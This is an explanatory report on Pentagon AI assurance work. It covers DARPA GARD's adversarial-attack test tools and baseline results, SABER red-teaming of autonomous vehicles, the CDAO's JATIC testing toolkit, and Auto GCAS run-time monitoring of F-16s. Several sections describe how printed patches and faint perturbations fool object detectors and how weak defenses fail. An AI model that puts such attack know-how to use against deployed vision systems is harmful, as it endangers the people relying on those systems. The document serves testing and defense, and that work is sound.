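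The third output is a data set of photographs, described in *APRICOT* (2019), that show printed patches in real scenes. Each patch was meant to make one of three detectors report an object that isn't there. *Segment and Complete* (2021) lists 1,011 images of 60 patches. Its researchers were developing a defense that finds and removes patches, and they added pixel-by-pixel outlines of the patches to the data set.

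Testers cannot adapt a printed patch in a photograph to test a new defense. GARD's researchers therefore made a dynamic version with green screens in place of the patches. It includes data on the lighting in each scene, so a tester can insert a newly optimized patch and make it look roughly like a printed one.

Google Research contributed a self-study course in which students work out why "test dummies" fail. These are defenses that represent common ideas and that Google knows are broken. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that try to break published defenses, dates the course to 2020. The course addressed a pattern DARPA had noticed, in which researchers believed a defense would work against many attacks and then found that a minor variation defeated it.

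Draper justified the open release by comparing it to cryptography, where designers publish their schemes and let others try to break them. All four outputs fit that purpose because they help people find out whether a defense works, although ART also includes defenses that developers can apply.

### How well the defenses held up

GARD's main score, the defense figure of merit, measures how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defense recovers:

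$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M - P}{N - P}$$

N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, P is its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. A perfect defense scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. For images, DARPA set targets of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 for the three phases.

Two Six's documentation reports results for the simple defenses, mostly ordinary file compression, that served as baselines for the research teams. Saving an image as a JPEG, for example, may remove a faint adversarial pattern. The table draws on Armory's *Scenarios* and, for tracking, its *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, which uses scenes from the CARLA driving simulator.

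| Task and attack | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying satellite scenes; faint pattern over the whole image | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Classifying satellite scenes; patch on up to a quarter of the image | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Recognizing actions in video; altered border on a tenth of the frame | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| Classifying terrain from radar and optical images; patch on a twentieth of one sensor's image | 58% | 0% | 0% |
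| Tracking one object in simulated video | 54% | 16% | 18% |

Compression helped against the faint pattern, with a figure of merit of (40 − 6) / (93 − 6), or 0.39, enough to pass DARPA's target for the first phase. But Two Six had built that pattern against the undefended model, without accounting for compression. Compression recovered almost none of the lost performance against patches and borders. On the green-screen data, one attack made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99 percent of the time, with or without compression.

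How well a defense works also depends on the strength of the attack. One set of faint changes to video frames reduced a model's accuracy from 92 percent to zero. Compression restored it to 81 percent when the changes were smallest, but only to 23 percent when they were about four times larger. A robustness figure therefore means little without the limit the tester set on the size of the changes.

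The test closest to a drone's view used simulated overhead images. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, a patch cut an undefended detector's score from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The detector missed 80 percent of the real objects, up from 29 percent, and false detections rose from about 3 per image to 56. With depth data as well as color, the detector scored 0.14 under attack, and compression raised that only to 0.16. The tests used only 20 images, so the small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.65 to 0.05.

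Defenses also reduce performance when there is no attack. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which test tracking of several objects at once, the undefended tracker scored 0.55 normally and 0.48 under one of the patch attacks. Adding compression as a defense lowered the normal score to 0.42, a larger drop than the attack caused, and the score under attack to 0.34.

DARPA's second score divides a new defense's gain, M − P, by the gain from a baseline defense. These figures show that even a perfect defense could miss DARPA's targets. The target for images in the last phase was 3, but with compression as the baseline against the faint pattern, a defense that got every satellite image right would score (100 − 6) / (40 − 6), or about 2.8. For video, the final target was 100, but the best possible score against the altered border is about 33. Where compression lowers accuracy, as with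 the satellite patch, any defense that works gets a negative score. DARPA had suggested adversarial training as a baseline instead, but a stronger baseline would make the targets even harder to reach.

The research teams' own defenses were presumably better than file compression. Turek described them in 2024 as "state-of-the-art", but DARPA does not appear to have published their scores against the program's targets. Most defenses in this field fail, so even the best available could be weak.

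Some of GARD's tests were also less realistic than the physical attacks they represented. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) follows the set-up of the program's seventh evaluation, which digitally inserted patches into simulated images instead of rendering them as objects in the scene. To make the test more realistic, the researchers had to recreate every scene because the released data lacked essential information about how the simulator had produced it.

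Work on defenses has continued since GARD ended. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defense for self-driving cars that its developers tested outdoors against a printed patch. To save computing power, one version runs the full defense only after the detector has missed an object in three consecutive frames. That version ranked second in the outdoor test among defenses that do not assume a particular attack. The three-frame delay may be tolerable for a stop sign, since an attacker generally has to hide the sign for many frames to make a car run it.

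### The handover to the CDAO

In its call for proposals, DARPA wanted the test bed to be "ready for transition" by the last phase and in a form that other organizations could use. The defense teams had to deliver code, analysis and publications, but the call gave them no similar instruction about transition.

The handover began before DARPA announced it. According to Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company started work in 2023 on a version of Armory for the CDAO's JATIC program. It copied the DARPA version and then changed it until the two diverged "radically". At first it kept the new code on a closed server because the CDAO had not yet decided how to handle open-source software. Two Six proposed to JATIC's leaders that the new version publicly replace the original by the end of 2023, under the name armory-library. It released version 23.12 that December.

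The redesign made the tool easier to adopt. The original ran in containers, while armory-library is a Python package that testers can install with one command and combine with other tools. Two Six Technologies acknowledges support from both the original DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC, and the Army contract is the best evidence that the tool moved beyond the DARPA program.

In March 2024, Turek said publicly that some of GARD's tools and capabilities had gone to the CDAO, which could adapt them to the department's needs. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 but nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending. Further development then depended on the CDAO, the companies or volunteers.

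IBM made a second tool for JATIC, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). It contains a selection of ART's methods for people who test military AI, with guides, a graphical front end for users who write little code, and support for JATIC's common interface. HEART's documentation describes it as "operation-ready" and suited to real military uses. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM's page for a defense testing conference, gives drones and surveillance as examples, but neither page names a particular system tested with HEART.

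Armory has been much less active since the handover. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, recorded the last change to the original Armory in January 2024. Two Six had said it would archive that repository during 2024 but had not done so by September 2025. The latest release of armory-library was 24.6.1, from June 26, 2024, although Two Six had promised JATIC's other contractors a release every quarter. The company still maintained the library, and its engineers last changed the code in July 2025. Three people had contributed over the previous year, compared with 35 over the project's history, and the package was downloaded 61 times in a month.

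Pentagon testers could still be using the software heavily despite its low public downloads, since they may get it from JATIC's own server. But the public record suggests that its maker keeps it working without developing it much further. ART now belongs to the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm, which maintains it for users far beyond the military, so it does not depend on a single Pentagon contract.

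### Whether any defenses transitioned

Armory-library is at stage 2, funding by a receiving office, because of its Army contract. If that contract has ended, armory-library may no longer be at stage 2. HEART is also at stage 2 because IBM built it in collaboration with JATIC. The photographs and Google's course are at stage 1. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists GARD's public tools on its website, but this does not mean that the office funds them.

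GARD's defenses are at stage 1 at best. Turek spoke of "tools and capabilities" going to the CDAO, which could include defenses, but the products traceable from GARD to JATIC are for testing. HEART's documentation is for test engineers and sorts its methods by whether the attack would work physically, how it changes the input, and how much the attacker knows about the model. A developer could build a defense from ART into a military detector, but that would be a separate project with its own buyer.

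This outcome makes some sense because a defense has to suit a particular model, reduces accuracy or takes more computing power, and may stop working when the next attack appears. A test library becomes more useful when someone publishes a new attack, because its maintainers can add it. Trusting a weak defense could also be worse than having none, so a tool that exposes weak defenses is valuable even if it protects nothing by itself.

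But a test result only helps if someone can act on it. If a tester using HEART found that a printed patch hides trucks from an Army drone, the program office could retrain the detector, add a sensor or keep a person watching the video. GARD's published figures give limited reassurance about the technical fixes. Depth data helped in the simulated scenes, but in the terrain test a patch on the radar image reduced accuracy to zero even though the optical image was untouched.

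### SABER and the move to field tests

DARPA's *SABER* explains that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The program, DARPA's next in this area, aims to build a model red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The test systems are a drone and RACER, an off-road vehicle from another DARPA program, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

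The contracts are recent and fairly small. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin won one worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*, and BAE Systems won one for $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and evaluation tools. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, then a similar round with drones. If the schedule began with the February contracts, the ground exercises should be under way now and last into early 2027.

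SABER again mainly funds attacks and assessment, but it found possible users earlier than GARD did. Its partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. RACER is an experimental vehicle, so tests on it would not by themselves bring SABER's tools to stage 3.

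## The shared test toolset built to receive the research

The explanation toolkit from XAI and the attack software from GARD went to the CDAO's JATIC program. JATIC differs from most organizations that take over research results because doing so is a large part of its job. Its contractors turn existing code for testing AI into software that a military tester can install and use.

The program has more time to do this than most DARPA programs. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*, the manual for one of the program's tools, gives the funding period as fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2029 and names the CDAO's Assessment and Assurance Division as the manager.

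### The gap between researchers and testers

CDAO's February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, lists three problems. The department's AI testers lacked experience and knowledge of the field. Their tools were hard to extend across the military's many computing environments, platforms and missions. They also had too few tools for testing under realistic operational conditions, such as fog in front of a drone's camera.

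The CDAO placed JATIC between the services' program offices and researchers working on AI for kinds of data that only the military has. The program offices had "huge interest and demand" for AI but little expertise and no central investment to draw on. According to Kitware, without a shared program, each office built its own test tools, with few guarantees that they were mature or would work with anyone else's.

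The briefing also quotes a report that found that programs already paying for their own test tools still wanted shared ones. This is encouraging but limited evidence of demand, which GAO identified as one of the factors in DARPA's successful transitions. Program offices can say in a survey that they would like free software without committing any money, whereas demand of the kind GAO described usually comes with a budget.

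The CDAO divides AI testing into four levels: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people using it, and the whole system on realistic missions. JATIC covers only the first. The office argued that tools for testing models apply to many missions, while the later levels require more knowledge of each mission. That is sensible for a shared toolset, but JATIC can't complete a test by itself. Someone in a drone program, for example, has to run the detector through the tools and then apply the results to the drone.

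### One interface for models, data and scores

The central piece of JATIC is Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE), a set of rules maintained by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Pentagon-funded research center. The laboratory's document *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains that separately developed tools for the same problem rarely work together without extra code. One detector may expect an image's color channels before its height and width, and another after them. Ten models and ten data sets make 100 possible pairs, many of which may need their own conversion code. With a common format, a tester writes one wrapper for each model and each data set, 20 in all, and every pair works.

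MAITE defines five kinds of component:

| Component | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Return any item on request, as an image, its correct answer and a record with at least an identifier |
| Data loader | Supply the items in batches |
| Augmentation | Take a batch and return a changed version, for example with noise added |
| Model | Take a batch of images and return an answer for each |
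| Metric | Compare the model's answers with the correct ones and compute a score |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) specifies the formats. In object detection, an answer is a list of boxes, with a label and a score for each. Correct answers and predictions use the same format, so any metric can compare them. A model only has to accept images and return answers in this format, so a contractor could wrap a proprietary detector without revealing how it works.

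Once the components are in place, a single function runs the test, and a tester can replace one part without changing the others. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024), a detector scored 0.37 on four photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The only change for the second run was to add random noise with an augmentation from another software library, and the score fell to 0.23. The example shows how little work a second test takes, though four photographs are far too few to establish anything about the detector.

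Programming tools can automatically check that a component has the right parts, but not whether those parts mean what they should. The photographs in the laboratory's example come from a public collection that records a box as one corner followed by a width and a height. For a potted plant, these numbers are 102.49, 118.47, 7.9 and 17.31. MAITE requires two opposite corners, so the wrapper has to convert the last two numbers to 110.39 and 135.78. If a tester forgot this step, the component would still pass the check because it would supply four numbers per box, but the scores would be wrong. The laboratory documents the intended meanings and acknowledges that the checker can't enforce them. MAITE also has no standard yet for recording how a tester assembled a test, and an auditor would need that record to repeat the test.

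### What the packages measure

The data package DataEval checks for problems before anyone runs a model. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes four groups of checks. The cleaning tools find duplicates and outliers. The bias tools look for correlations that a model could learn as shortcuts, as might happen if every truck in the collection stood on a paved road. The feasibility tools estimate the lowest error any model could reach on the data, which would show a program office whether its accuracy requirement is achievable. The shift tool compares images from operations with those used in training. It could warn a unit that foggy images are unlike anything in the training set, but someone would still have to measure how badly the detector performs on them.

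The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) measures this with simulated conditions. Kitware developed it from research on how human and machine vision relate, done for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's agency for satellite imagery and maps. NRTK takes ordinary test images and degrades them in controlled ways. Some of its functions darken or blur an image. Others use a physical model of the optics, the sensor and the air between the camera and the scene. With these, an engineer can test how much vibration a detector tolerates before the camera needs stabilizing hardware, or whether a cheaper 8-bit sensor would be good enough. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* rates haze, vibration, turbulence and water on the lens as high-severity risks, and sensor noise and lens distortion as low-severity ones.

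XAITK provides saliency maps, and HEART provides the adversarial attacks. Kitware has been exploring ways to combine the packages, for example by using a saliency map to explain why a detector failed in simulated haze. Smaller tools in the 2024 briefing handle routine tasks, including one that writes a standard test report in PowerPoint.

Organizations with a commercial machine learning platform can add the packages to it, and the CDAO offered a ready-made open-source platform called RAVEN to those without one. Checkmaite provides a graphical interface to the tools for people who know their data and models but don't want to learn each package. The interface addresses the shortage of experienced testers about as well as software can. The CDAO said it aimed to get testers without AI expertise to an 80 to 90 percent solution.

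### Testing an aerial detector, step by step

Suppose a tester has to decide whether a detector trained on clear aerial photographs can go on a drone that will fly in haze. The tester should start by checking the data. Near-identical frames from one flight in both the training and test sets will inflate the detector's score, so the tester runs the duplicate check and removes them. The bias and shift checks then show which conditions the remaining images leave out.

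*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, by Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis, publicly demonstrates the next steps. They use a single photograph from VisDrone, a public collection of drone imagery, and YOLO, a common detector, which finds 5 people, 15 cars, 1 motorcycle and 2 trucks. They wrap the detector, the photograph and the metric for MAITE and treat these 23 detections as the correct answers.

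This choice saves the work of labeling, but the score then measures only how closely the detector's answers in haze match its answers in clear air. If the detector missed a truck in the original photograph, missing it again in haze doesn't lower the score. A tester who wants to know how many vehicles the drone will miss needs labels made by people.

The metric is mean average precision. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps a reference box closely enough, with the shared area at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. For each type of object, the software computes

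$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\,\in\,\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} p(r)$$

Here r is a share of the reference objects, and p(r) is the highest precision (the share of detections that are correct) at which the detector finds at least that many of them. If it never finds that many, p(r) is 0.

For example, a detector working in haze might draw three truck boxes where there are four reference trucks. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, wrong and right. The first box alone finds a quarter of the trucks with a precision of 1, so p(r) is 1 for r = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Finding half the trucks requires accepting all three boxes, two of which are correct, so p(r) is 2/3 for r = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The detector never finds more than half, so p(r) is 0 for the other five values of r. The average precision is (3 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 11, or about 0.45.

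The final score is the average of the scores for each type of object, which can be misleading on a small test. In the VisDrone photograph, the lone motorcycle accounts for a quarter of the score. Missing only the motorcycle would lower the detector's score from 1 to 0.75, while missing only one of the 15 cars would lower it to about 0.98.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis first run the test with the haze factor set to zero and get the expected score of exactly 1. They then raise the factor from 0 to 2.7 in 30 steps and plot the scores. The resulting degradation curve falls in nearly a straight line and reaches zero at a factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappear well before medium-sized ones.

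The engineers partly attribute this pattern to a depth map that makes the haze thickest near the horizon. But the published code for the 30 steps doesn't pass a depth map to the haze function, which then treats everything in the scene as equally far away. If the haze was uniform, the distant objects probably disappeared first because they were small. A realistic test would need the depth map, since fog hides a truck two kilometers away much more than one directly below.

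A second series adds as many as 275 water droplets to the lens. That curve is less regular because where the droplets land matters as well as how many there are. The engineers recommend repeating the test with different random placements, and they suggest lens cleaning or a water-repellent coating for work at sea.

The sample report concludes that the detector copes with light haze, that a haze factor of about 1.0 "erases small and background detections", and that use above 1.5 would require mitigation or more training. A unit needs this kind of limit but can't use it yet, because weather forecasts give visibility in meters and the demonstration doesn't convert its haze factor into meters. The conversion would require real distances in the scene and, ideally, photographs taken in fog of known density.

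OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* shows how checkmaite automates the last steps. It runs another VisDrone detector on three images at five levels of blur, compares the scores with a minimum of 0.15 and writes the report. The developers say they chose that minimum arbitrarily, and no package in JATIC can set it for a real program.

Larger tests also take time. According to the tutorial, varying three settings with five values each requires 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 passes through the data. The tutorial's detector took about 2.2 seconds per image without a graphics processor, so 125 passes over 1,000 images would take about three days. Checkmaite saves only the scores, not the degraded images, so a tester who wants to see what a failure looked like has to generate the images again.

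The largest uncertainty is whether the simulated conditions resemble real ones. According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, as of February 2026 the developers had verified that the code worked as intended but had not finished comparing its output with real degraded imagery. They call the results "indicative rather than authoritative" and warn that applying two effects one after the other may not reproduce what happens when both occur together. The default settings assume ordinary color images, so infrared and radar sensors need different ones. The developers also say NRTK is not appropriate for certification, although the demonstration casts its user as the engineer responsible for "certifying" a drone's detector. NRTK is better suited to finding the conditions worth testing in flight, which could still save a program a lot of flying.

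### Images first, then language models

JATIC's first tools were for image classification and object detection. In its briefing, the CDAO explained why it was starting with model testing but not why it chose images. The most likely reason is that suitable research was available. XAITK and NRTK both worked on images, and so did most of GARD's public tests. The military also already had image detectors. And detector output is easy to standardize, because the same metric can score any detectors that draw labeled boxes.

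A language model that summarizes intelligence reports is harder to test because many different summaries could be acceptable, so the test needs a scoring guide or a human judge. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, is harder still because each action changes its next input, which a fixed data set can't represent. MAITE's general design could extend to other kinds of AI, but someone has to define the inputs, outputs and accompanying records for each one. NRTK's haze and lens droplets have no direct equivalent in text.

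In 2024, the CDAO acknowledged that generative AI had made it even more important to evaluate people and AI together. JATIC focused on the model alone and left out this joint evaluation. Checkmaite's documentation still describes only image classification and object detection.

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a more general tool, an "evaluation harness" that could assess "any AI system", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, is to include a common model interface, a scoring system and automatic reports, and the government intends to use it in many programs. All of this resembles JATIC, but the request also covers attacks through prompts, operation on poor networks, use on classified systems, and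 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and mixed teams.

DefenseScoop's account doesn't mention JATIC, so it is unclear whether the new harness would replace the older tools, incorporate them or be built without them. The Pentagon was asking for a second shared test system while the first still had three years of planned funding. Some of JATIC's contractors may adapt more easily than its software. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes MAGNET, a separate toolkit in development for evaluating generative AI.

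### Who has used the tools

No public source appears to name a weapon program, test range, service or contractor that has run JATIC's tools on a real military system. There are signs of use, but none identifies such a case.

The best of them concern NRTK, whose developers planned two conference presentations for March 2026 using non-public data, one on maritime images with simulated droplets and the other on wide-area overhead images. They also report feedback from test engineers who use the toolkit. Some of these images and engineers are probably military, but the developers do not identify the engineers' employers or any system under test.

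The CDAO's own testers have supported real programs, and the 2024 briefing includes lessons they learned from several of them. They advise holding back data for later, because the first split into training and test sets will almost certainly be wrong, and expecting to replace the initial metrics. *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program* (Elliot and Mehmood, 2024) similarly promised lessons from testing "critical AI systems", including how to measure changes in data over time and how to test AI connected to older equipment. Neither source establishes that the testers used JATIC's packages. Both were promoting the program to possible users, so an example of such use would have helped their case.

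Contractors' accounts are no more specific. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes work on JATIC's test platform in some detail and credits it with a direct effect on military missions, but names no system tested on the platform. MITRE's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) Joint AI Test Infrastructure* (2023) is an outreach proposal for a student project on the tools.

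CDAO's *Analytic Tools* claimed more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, a search engine for Pentagon policy documents, but gave no figure for JATIC, which appeared on the same page. The comparison is a little unfair because far more people in the Pentagon look up policies than test object detectors, and a few hundred regular users could make JATIC a success.

Such use might stay secret for good reason, since a report on how much fog defeats a drone's detector would be valuable to an enemy. The public also can't see downloads from JATIC's own server, which is open only to people with a military, government or affiliated research center address. But a program office could disclose that it used the tools and still withhold the results, and after more than three years of funding, it seems reasonable to expect that at least one would have done so.

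On public evidence, MAITE, DataEval and NRTK are at stage 2, alongside XAITK and HEART. None can be placed at stage 4 either, because no rule that binds program managers seems to require them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the rules for buying software, using a targeting model as one of its scenarios. The core rules encourage reusable test tools and automated data collection, but give less detail on what makes an AI model acceptable, such as how it should perform as conditions change. Supplementary guidance from the CDAO covers this. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a guide for programs preparing to use AI, lists JATIC under resources, but a program manager can follow all of these rules and guidance without installing the software.

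### Money, staff and the new website

JATIC doesn't appear to have its own public budget line, so its cost is hard to estimate. The only contract with a clear price is Kitware's one-year, $2.2 million award for XAITK and NRTK. The 2024 briefing lists 11 tools from seven developers. At Kitware's average of $1.1 million per tool, all 11 would cost about $12 million a year. But several of the others look much smaller, and the estimate excludes the platform and government staff.

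The closest public budget line doesn't show whether JATIC's funding ended. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows about $12.4 million for fiscal 2023, $13.0 million for 2024 and $9.3 million for 2025, followed by a request of zero for 2026. The line's description covers other assurance work and doesn't mention JATIC. According to the description, the office was consolidating and moving some of the money, so the zero may reflect a change in bookkeeping, a real cut, or both.

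No public count of JATIC's staff exists. Contractors write most of the software and may also help run the program. For instance, Intelligence Community News' *Greystones secures CDAO AI Talent 2.0 contract* (2024) lists a staffing contract under JATIC. In November 2026, an unnamed source told Vincent that several senior jobs in the renamed office were vacant, but did not say whether any of those jobs involved overseeing testing.

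Development was still active this year. NRTK had passed version 1.0, its developers were adding support for video, and in July the CDAO's website still described JATIC as a current program. The CDAO moved to a new website in November, and it is unclear whether the JATIC page was kept. The manuals for MAITE, NRTK and checkmaite are on public sites for open-source software, so a program office that knows the tools by name can still find them. But one that is looking for a way to test a detector may no longer come across JATIC on the Pentagon's main AI website.

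## Automatic ground collision avoidance: an assurance method that reached the fleet

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a piece of assurance work that predates JATIC. The software takes control of a jet just before it would hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it is installed on more than 600 US Air Force F-16s. It contains no machine learning, and it took nearly thirty years to get from the first research to the squadrons.

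Automatic ground collision avoidance prevents what pilots call controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

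Auto GCAS uses run-time assurance, a design in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller during operation and takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, known as the Simplex architecture.

| Part | Job | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Operates the vehicle, without anyone having to prove it safe | The pilot |
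| Monitor | Predicts whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit | Software that compares a predicted recovery path with a terrain map |
| Backup controller | Makes a simple response that engineers can test thoroughly | An autopilot that rolls the wings level and pulls up |
| Decision logic | Selects which commands reach the vehicle | A switch to the autopilot and back |

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still save the vehicle, which gives this switching rule:

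$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(t;x') \in C_A \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here u_des is the primary controller's command, u_b is the backup's, and u_act is the one that reaches the vehicle. If the vehicle followed u_des, its state (position, speed and attitude) a moment later would be x′. If the backup then took over, the state t seconds later would be φ(t;x′). C_A is the set of allowed states, which for a jet are all those above the terrain.

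The rule works because the monitor passes a command only if the backup could still escape afterwards. If the next command fails the check, the vehicle can take the escape found in the previous check. A computer can simulate only a limited time ahead, so the predicted path must also end in a state that engineers know is safe. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the vehicle is, and longer predictions are more sensitive to errors.

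The rule works the same way whether the primary controller is a person, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network, and engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time someone updates the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want a separate reason to trust the primary controller. Newer designs make the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe, instead of switching abruptly to a backup. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies that approach to a research F-16.

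### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the jet on the map, and the software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of its highest points. The software continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path, plus a safety buffer, touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot hears a sound and sees converging arrows on the head-up display before the recovery starts, and regains control once the jet will clear the ground.

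Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 250 meters per second, about 490 knots. It loses 250 × sin 30° = 125 meters of height every second. If the roll takes 1.5 seconds, the jet drops 188 meters before the pull-up starts. About one of the five g offsets gravity, which leaves four to bend the flight path into an arc. The total height lost is

$$h = v \sin\gamma \cdot t_r + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

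where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, t_r the time the roll takes, n the pull in g, and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The second term comes to 62,500 × 0.134 / (4 × 9.81), or 213 meters. The jet therefore needs about 401 meters, and the monitor has to act above that height. The same calculation for other angles gives very different heights:

| Dive angle | Lost during the roll | Lost during the pull-up | Total |
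|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 97 m | 54 m | 151 m |
| 30° | 188 m | 213 m | 401 m |
| 45° | 265 m | 467 m | 732 m |
| 60° | 325 m | 796 m | 1,121 m |

A fixed trigger at 401 meters would act far too late in the 45-degree dive and needlessly interrupt the pilot in the 15-degree one. Auto GCAS avoids both problems by basing its trigger on the time left before impact. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22 program chose a cheaper approach that kept the recovery maneuver but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

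The 1.5 seconds for the roll is an assumption, since the actual time depends on how far the jet has to roll. Auto GCAS's designers used the same figure for a different purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Engineers then calculated the "time available", which is how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would have scraped the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds as the dividing line. An alert pilot would already have acted before the time available fell below that, so an automatic recovery that starts later should not annoy anyone.

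Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that her team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. In the 30-degree dive, an alert pilot would pull up by about 589 meters, and Auto GCAS would take over between 501 and 432 meters. A maneuver started below 401 meters would come too late. The system therefore has to act between 589 and 401 meters, a band the jet crosses in a second and a half.

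### Preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked doing no harm as the system's first requirement, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions last.

To avoid harm, the software must not start a recovery during aerial refueling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that might otherwise make the jet roll upside down and pull into the ground. To avoid interfering, the software must stay inactive during landings and allow low-level flight, strafing and close formation. The ranking means that Auto GCAS will sometimes do nothing while a jet crashes. This is easier to accept because an inactive system leaves the jet no worse off than having no system, while a mistaken takeover could kill a pilot who was flying safely.

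The F-16 already had six manual warning systems. Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed after their introduction. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often went off so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off. Pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS, and during its development one pilot said they probably would after a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision coming.

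Simple arithmetic supports this pilot's point. By May 2016, about twenty months after the first installations, the Air Force had counted four saves. If 600 jets had each flown 200 hours a year since then, they would have flown 200,000 hours in total, or 50,000 for every save. A system that malfunctioned once every 5,000 hours would seem reliable, but it would have produced forty false fly-ups in that time, ten for every save.

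In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro reports that AFRL's tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the usual statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, provided that the tests resembled real emergencies. The test pilots provoked these recoveries on purpose, so the result is evidence that the maneuver works when needed, but it doesn't measure the rate of false fly-ups in ordinary flying.

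Pilots also disliked the idea of giving up control. The test team at first let them override the autopilot at any time, but changed its mind after flights over varied terrain. NLR, the Dutch aerospace center, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog as saying that a 0.3-second override could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The final design locks the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. A pilot can still pull up harder than the autopilot does. One of the first pilots saved did so, and the aircraft bottomed out about 1,300 feet higher than it would have under the autopilot alone. Pilots can also cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or a firm push on the stick.

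Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for flying close to the ground. The maneuver probably also helped pilots accept the system, because they already learn to roll level and pull up in an emergency and could understand what the jet was doing. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity improved pilots' opinion of the system.

### Three decades to the cockpit

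Work on Auto GCAS began in the mid-1980s with an experimental F-16. Shapiro credits the idea to five computer scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), while the Service to America Medals program, which honors federal employees, traces it to Lockheed Martin. The software worked, but operational aircraft then could not store enough terrain data.

According to Shapiro, the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the program then stopped because of an analysis of crashes involving disoriented pilots. The halt probably affected plans to field the system more than it affected research, some of which evidently continued. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes tests by a team from the US and Swedish air forces, NASA and Lockheed Martin. The United States was losing four or five aircraft a year to these crashes, and Sweden's rate was about twice as high. The US Air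 Force and NASA demonstrated the system in 1998, and FlightGlobal reports that it still had a few bugs.

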